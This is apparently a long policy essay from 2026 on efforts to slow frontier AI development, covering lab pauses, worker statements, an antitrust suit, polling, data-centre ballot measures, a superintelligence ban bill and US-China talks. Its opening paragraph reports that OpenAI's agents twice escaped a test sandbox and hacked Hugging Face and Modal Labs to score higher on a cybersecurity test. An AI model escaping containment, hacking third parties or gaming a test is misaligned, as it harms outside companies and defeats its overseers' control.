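OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that one pause, in the training of GPT-6 Astra, lasted a little more than two weeks, and that the company's largest planned training run reportedly remained on hold in September. Later that month OpenAI's agents escaped again, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI,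 SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports a second pause.

OpenAI's example shows that a leading company can stop training without a legal order, even in the middle of a race. But OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own systems, which it had commercial reasons to fix, and it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users soon after the first pause. Companies in many industries halt production to repair a fault, and they are seldom thinking of giving up the product when they do.

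A week after the July disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, which suggests that some employees still expected signing to harm them. Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 in early August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not promise to slow down themselves.

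On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested and that his announcement drew more than 115 million views.

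In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon explains why people build something they fear. He thinks many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risk. He thinks people at Anthropic understand it well, but expect nobody else to behave responsibly and conclude that they had better build it first. If he is right about Anthropic, more warnings will not change what its staff do, because they already believe them. They would need reason to expect restraint from their competitors.

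Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Yet these people keep the company running. Besides Coxon's, Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, names one other recent departure from Anthropic, Jon Benton's. Benton complained that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Two resignations are very few compared with more than a thousand signatures.

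On 12 September Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general idea the same day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis thought the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

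None of them had agreed to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hoped to gain perhaps a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so at least one promise from September had produced a change that outsiders could observe. The norm taking shape among the companies is to build advanced AI carefully. Opponents of superscale AI need a norm against building it at all, which a company could violate even if it built carefully.

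The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump also said at the event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", which does not encourage companies to abstain.

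### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, which many reports still call xAI) and Google. They allege that the leaders' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent subscribers across the United States. Their evidence also includes the July statement, in which employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

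American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply, because customers then get less for their money, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that a group of competitors cannot defend such a rule by arguing that competition is dangerous. Companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

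This puts the law at odds with what a norm among rivals requires. Companies can use public statements to assure one another that they will hold back, but a plaintiff can treat the same statements as evidence of a conspiracy. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Fortune reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. But the July signatories say competition makes it very difficult for a company to restrain itself alone, and lobbying for hard measures belongs to the wide reading. The subscribers want to forbid coordinated private restraint, on which the narrow reading largely depends.

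Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. Several current and former officials also doubt that an exemption is necessary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

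Altman and Kanter are probably right about much of this work. Any company can admit evaluators or strengthen its own safeguards without asking a competitor. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. But the analysis warns that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or the timing of releases, which companies would have to discuss if they wanted to hold back together. They could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but then the norm would depend on a government's approval.

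The antitrust suit may well fail. Musk's "Dario is right" sets no limit on the speed of AI development and does not oblige him to do anything. In November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a federal judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but that ruling does not decide whether the leaders made an agreement. Even if the suit fails, it may influence what companies say next. A vague endorsement is fairly safe legally but gives rivals little assurance. They would get much more from a promise not to train beyond a stated level unless others do, but such a promise would be easier to attack in court.

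### How much leverage researchers have

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies compete hard for them, so researchers might be able to enforce a norm that governments won't. Amodei offers some evidence. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls the process a "race to the top".

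Amodei has an interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a clear case of soft power. It spreads only practices that a company can adopt while it goes on building, since candidates cannot choose Anthropic for refusing to develop advanced AI when it does develop it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race as well. Coxon's career fits this objection, because Anthropic's reputation for caution attracted a researcher who made its models more capable. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relates that he left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its work on safety, and that his job there was to train new models.

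Refusing to work for any of the companies would be a stronger sanction, but its effect depends on how easily they can replace the people who refuse. Coxon accepted that his resignation would not by itself slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If a project needs 200 specialists and 1,000 people could do the work, 801 must refuse to leave it one person short. If only 250 could do it, 51 are enough. Fewer refusals may raise salaries and cause delays, but they do not stop the project. A norm of refusing is therefore much more effective when specialists are scarce, though mainly if many refuse at once, as molecular biologists did in the moratorium before the Asilomar conference.

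AI is also changing how many specialists a project needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, but suppose that automation cut the number of specialists needed from 200 to 50. If 250 people were qualified, stopping the project would then take 201 refusals instead of 51. If researchers can stop superscale AI by withholding their work, they may soon lose that power.

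When the most worried employees resign, their replacements will probably worry less, and a company that loses its internal critics may find it easier to go on. Hubinger and Marks would have had less authority if they had quit years ago. But if every worried researcher stays to be a good influence, the company has all the staff it needs. Coxon's appeal to his colleagues partly avoids the choice between leaving and staying. He asked them to use the moment to demand different conditions, rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Staff who jointly threatened to stop work unless their employer met such conditions could put real pressure on it without resigning.

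Reputation gives companies some reason to listen to calls for restraint. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model earlier in 2026 after deciding that it posed unusual cybersecurity threats, and The Business Times notes that the company has long presented itself as the more responsible developer. But Anthropic and OpenAI have filed confidentially to go public, and The Business Times asks how investors eager for profits would react to a slowdown. A company with such shareholders has to weigh their disapproval against its staff's.

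Coxon is fairly optimistic about agreements between American laboratories, and thinks incidents like the Hugging Face attack have made them more feasible. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, and says that doing so might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He does not believe any company can develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated industry-wide slowdown. Amodei expressed a similar view of the commercial race in January 2026, months before he called for a slowdown. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he predicted that competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, and wrote that the only solution was legislation.

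## From public opinion to binding law

For public dislike of superscale AI to become binding law, enough voters have to care about the issue for politicians to notice, and somebody has to organise those voters. A legislature then has to pass a bill that survives a veto, and officials have to enforce it against some of the world's richest companies. Premise 3 begins with the claim that public pressure seldom gets that far. The evidence from American politics in 2026 is mixed. Congress did not act on polls that found wide support for pausing AI development, but dozens of towns voted to keep out the data centres where companies train and run their models.

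### How many people want a pause

The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% thought that AI was already advanced enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 30.6% to 39.8% wanted them to continue for the sake of large benefits (IRTAFAX, 2026). Public First began interviewing five days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after the heads of four AI companies endorsed a slowdown, so public opinion may have been unusual at the time.

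Polls about particular proposals have found more support. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the plan and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in favour. In the Public First survey, only 44% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 chose a pause, while 40% chose to continue. Republicans and Trump voters are not identical groups, but the wording probably explains more of the gap. Data for Progress asked whether voters supported a single proposal, whereas Public First asked people to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing. The Sanders-Casar plan also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who liked only one of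 them could not easily say so.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned a more detailed poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI (30%) or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. Before answering, respondents read that such AI might bring enormous benefits, that it might outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that critics warn of extreme risks. This description was not one-sided, but some respondents may never have thought about the issue before reading it.

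Some of the answers in that poll seem weakly held. Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches to AI development separately, and people could support as many as they liked. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, slow and heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. Just under two-thirds of all respondents supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, but that figure might well have been lower if they could have chosen only one approach.

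Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026), called the Public First results a classic technology panic. In five of the six countries, at least a third of respondents rarely or never use AI, and he expects their fear to fade as they gain experience. The Bryson Gillette poll partly supports him, because daily users were among those most in favour of unrestricted development. But people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do were more worried than those who scored badly. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Using AI and knowing about it seem to affect opinion differently.

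Support is strongest for regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 American adults in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* interprets a nine-country survey as a demand for rules rather than bans. About half the public prefers a pause to continued progress. Perhaps three in ten Americans think superhuman AI should never exist, and only they already hold the norm that would prevent superscale AI permanently.

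### Why politicians can ignore a majority

An opinion affects elections only if people vote on it. Political scientists call the importance voters attach to an issue its salience, and the salience of AI risk was very low in mid-2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and still ranked two other issues above AI. A politician who ignored these voters' fears would have lost very few of their votes.

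Jain attributes this to the danger remaining theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. Fatalism may also contribute, since people who think nothing can stop a danger have little reason to choose a candidate who promises to stop it. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and only 23% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it.

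AI can quickly become more important to voters. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a poll, taken just after the November midterm elections, in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. This is not directly comparable with the 6%, because voters can call any number of issues major but can choose only two top ones, and because the later question included data centres, which many people blame for their electricity bills. Some of the increase is probably real, given the escaped AI agents that summer and the resignations that autumn. But voters who are angry about electricity prices might not object to superintelligence if someone else paid for the power.

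### Small protests and a divided movement

Opposition to superintelligence is unusually broad. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to a Democratic president. Signing a statement takes little commitment, though, and this one did not change the White House's position. Its director of science policy had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk, and its chief adviser on AI had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

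Far fewer people have joined protests. About 200 marched in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, in what Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest American AI safety protest up to then. Earlier ones had drawn about 25 people. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February and hundreds in November.

Activists often cite political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns almost never fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, or 60,000 times the San Francisco march. The figure is a poor guide to campaigns about AI because Chenoweth derived it from campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, not to change a policy. Chenoweth has since identified two campaigns that failed despite passing the threshold, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain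 from 2011, and many successful campaigns never reached it. Such high participation may also reflect wide support rather than cause success.

A small protest can influence a few well-chosen people. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the San Francisco march, and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. They wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if everyone else did. Google did not, but Trazzi counts the protest as a success because Hassabis gave conditional support for a pause at Davos four months later. Nobody can tell whether he would have done so without the hunger strike. Understanding AI notes that asking for a conditional pause avoids disputes about how a pause would work. Avoiding those disputes helps hold a coalition together, but legislators would eventually have to settle the details.

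The wider coalition is hard to assemble. Child safety groups, trade unions, opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction all want to restrain the industry, but some of them regard talk of extinction as the industry's own hype. Many local campaigns concentrate on water, and some AI safety advocates think these campaigns greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. Understanding AI agrees with those advocates. After the February march in London, Phil Hazelden, a programmer worried about extinction, complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". In North Carolina, a political committee led by an AI safety advocate backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a primary challenger endorsed by Sanders. The two camps were spending money and effort against each other while Sanders was becoming their best-known ally in Congress.

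Critics have had more success against AI systems that governments use. Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab found 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled or paused automated decision systems, such as those that help officials assess benefit claims. Some stopped because of legal action and others by internal decision, often after criticism from civil society. But an AI company that dropped superscale AI would give up far more than these public bodies did, because it expects superscale AI to be the most valuable product in history. Redden and colleagues also found that challenging a system once it is in place takes a great deal of work and money.

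### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar have written the kind of law that the wide reading needs. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and prison sentences of up to 20 years, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

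Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, so the pause would cover any model near today's frontier. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the new department could order that a dangerous system be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

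The definition of superintelligence is less settled. The summary that the sponsors released in early September covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The word "match" would have extended the ban to something close to what Aguirre calls AGI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the version they introduced on 23 September defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

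Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but careful reading, finds that the bill would ban more than superintelligence. It would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the ban would cover products already in use. Reason treats this as a defect, but someone who wants to stop superscale AI early might want the ban to reach this far, since a ban that begins only when superintelligence exists would come too late. The bill's breadth makes it harder to pass, because voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not expect to lose the AI they use at work.

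The bill was still in committee at the end of November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends, but TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it in January. By then Democrats will control both chambers, which improves its chances of a hearing. But Trump has called warnings about AI risk a "HOAX", and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Many Democrats may not want to go as far as Sanders either. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would forbid only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and he hopes some Republicans would support it. If that ban worked, it might block the fastest route to superscale AI without affecting current products.

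A governor or president can also block a bill by vetoing it. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that would have required far less of developers than Sanders and Casar propose. He signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. A year later, as Dima reports, he ordered the state to apply new standards for overseeing AI sooner than planned, and to study whether the most advanced models need a mandatory "kill switch". So regulation can still follow a veto, but none of these steps forbids a company to build superscale AI.

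### How often majorities get what they want

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure how much ordinary Americans influence federal policy. They took 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government made each change within four years. After accounting for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the wishes of people on middle incomes made almost no difference. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

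Other political scientists dispute the first result. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that rich and middle-income Americans want such similar things that policy would be much the same whichever group politicians followed. Two years later, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of Gilens and Page's questions. Where they disagreed, the rich had only a slight advantage, getting their way 53% of the time compared with 47% for the middle-income group.

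The critics do not refute the bias towards the status quo, which matters more for AI. Developing superintelligence is legal now, so its opponents need to change the law, and between half and two-thirds of the public supports them, rather than 80%. If the record that Gilens and Page compiled is a fair guide, a pause is more likely to fail than to pass within four years. But the same bias would protect a ban once it became law, because the companies would then have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

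Income may also matter a little. In the Bryson Gillette poll, adults in households earning less than $50,000 ranked an immediate pause second among approaches to AI development. Adults in households earning more than $100,000 preferred to regulate AI like software, and an immediate pause was not in their top three. So if politicians do listen more to the affluent, they will hear more support for regulation than for a pause.

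The AI industry gained little from political spending in the November elections. Mother Jones reports that Musk spent $474 million backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for an individual donor, but Democrats won both chambers. Most of what divides the parties has nothing to do with AI, so this result is weak evidence about AI policy. Ohio is a better test. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that AI companies had put millions of dollars into races there, on both sides. Yet the Republican senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown by about five points, according to *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026). Brown's advertisements had called Husted "the face of data centers". Husted might have lost for other reasons in a bad year for his party, but other candidates will have noticed the advertisements.

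### The votes against data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided on about 40 local measures about data centres. Trackers differ on the exact number, but they agree that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Mother Jones puts the total vote against data centres at 77%, and cites an estimate by a campaign group, Data Center Resistance, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

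Many of these votes have legal force. In Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, more than 78% voted to ban data centres larger than 25 megawatts, which blocked a $2 billion project that Amazon had planned to begin in 2028 (Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*). One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. These measures came directly from public opinion, and they show that the first half of premise 3 does not always hold.

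Campaigns for a pause fail at steps that are much easier in a small town. A proposed data centre would be a visible building at a known address, and people expect it to affect their water, electricity bills and sleep. When developers proposed a billion-dollar project in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, hundreds of residents came to a planning meeting that normally drew three people. Opponents of data centres held 142 protests across 42 states in one weekend in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

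A local ballot measure also lets voters make the law themselves. Campaigners in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, needed 212 valid signatures to put a ban on the ballot. They finished with 229 and won more than 76% of the vote. The United States has no national ballot measure. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, putting a new statute on the ballot would take more than half a million signatures, and federal law could still override the statute. A town can also enforce a building ban more easily than a limit on training, because a building the size of several football fields is impossible to hide, but an inspector cannot tell from the street what a company is training inside it.

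A local vote does not always stop construction. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but work began within weeks. Statewide bans have been harder to win than local ones. In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). New York and Texas later halted some projects at state level.

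### Blocked or merely moved

Estimates of how much data center investment local opposition has stopped differ by a factor of two. The data service Heatmap Pro counts at least $260 billion in projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it between July and September (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for July to September. Data Center Watch also counts delayed projects, and its totals were $130 billion for the first quarter and $68 billion for the second. All these totals are uncertain, partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost, and some of the cancelled projects might never have found a customer.

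Computing capacity is a better measure for superscale AI than money. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) uses satellite images to track when construction begins. Developers started building data centres with a capacity of 11.7 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, a record, followed by 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter and 4.6 gigawatts in October. If November and December match October, the total for the second half of the year will be 22.2 gigawatts, only 5% less than at the second quarter's pace. Construction might have grown faster without the opposition, so the 5% is not an estimate of its effect. But any effect is small compared with the 58 gigawatts now under construction, which will nearly double the 65 gigawatts already in operation.

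These figures don't track where developers go after losing a site. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, but total construction stayed near its record, so much of the lost capacity has probably moved to places with less opposition or been replaced by other projects there. The most valuable projects may also be the last to be cancelled. In October, developers started building 720 megawatts for Anthropic at a campus in West Virginia and 461 megawatts for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan. A company short of sites could cut capacity that serves ordinary users before giving up its largest training run.

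Landes points out that the ballot measures on data centres were mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, not AI research. Some voters object to AI itself, and delays and extra costs slow every developer whatever the motive, as the movement against nuclear power found. But companies can meet many of the local complaints by paying for their own power lines and generators, and Virginia already requires them to cover some of the costs. If they do, opposition may weaken even if nobody changes their mind about superintelligence.

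Some politicians are trying to turn local opposition to data centres into state and national limits. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, which would use the centres' unpopularity to get AI itself regulated. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on construction, and Cleanview calculates that those states hold 41% of planned US data centre capacity. Most of the pledges affect only projects that have not broken ground. If the governors keep them, developers will have to look for sites in other states or abroad.

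## Whether restraint in one country restrains its rivals

A developer that cannot build in Ohio may build abroad instead. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would forbid American companies to put data centres in other countries, although TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* notes that he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. Such a rule would not bind foreign companies. If Congress passed everything Sanders and Casar propose, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could carry on. The international agreements their bill calls for would depend on other governments.

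Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who joined a protest in San Francisco, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does (Enikos.gr). The problem is worse if the rival's public is less worried or has less power over its government. A successful campaign in the leading country then gives the lead to that rival, which changes who builds superscale AI but doesn't prevent it.

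### What the two countries want

The Chinese public does seem less worried. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The Edelman Trust Barometer found a similar gap in 2025, when 72% of people in China and 32% in the United States trusted AI. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Neither survey asked about superintelligence. The gap is probably still real. Chinese citizens who do worry have no contested national elections where they could show it, and the police rarely permit protest marches.

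The two governments' positions don't match their publics'. Trump's voters are more worried, but he is much more hostile to international rules. In September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" but opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

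The Chinese government talks about rules far more readily. That summer President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". In September his minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). If the Communist Party fears losing political control to AI, it might be open to the argument that nobody could control a superintelligence.

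So far, though, China has refused to slow down. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", and he wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back (Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026)). According to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, the government regulates AI strictly at home but treats the international race as a separate matter and resists outside limits.

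### How much a lead allows

How quickly a rival could exploit American restraint depends on how far behind it is. Trump claimed in September that the United States led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people put the lead at two years. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind, and KPBS notes that by some measures they are just as capable as American ones.

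Suppose the American lead is nine months and every American company stops. Chinese companies would catch up in nine months if they kept up their pace. But they would have no new American models to distil, and if that halved their pace, they would need 18 months. If the lead were two years, catching up would take two years at their current pace and four years at half that pace.

The United States would therefore lose its margin if it paused for a few months, but it would probably stay in first place. It might also stay ahead through the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, if its lead is long or if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. But a permanent ban in one country would eventually use up any lead. One-sided restraint could not replace an agreement between governments, though it could still be useful if it gave them time to reach one.

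### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Campaigners asked for such an agreement in November, calling on Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Five days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The organisers, Trazzi's Stop The AI Race, arranged rallies in some 20 cities, and about 100 people marched in Paris. TVN's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, had published a draft agreement in May, modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

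At their September summit in Washington, the presidents had already set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he wants all American documents to use the new term. So the dialogue is about AI in general, and a promise about "super intelligence" need not concern superscale AI.

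Before the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said the main result on AI was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said the next day that he and Xi had also agreed to create some common safety mechanisms.

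VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding resembles Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers more kinds of military action but, like the earlier statement, doesn't limit what anyone may build.

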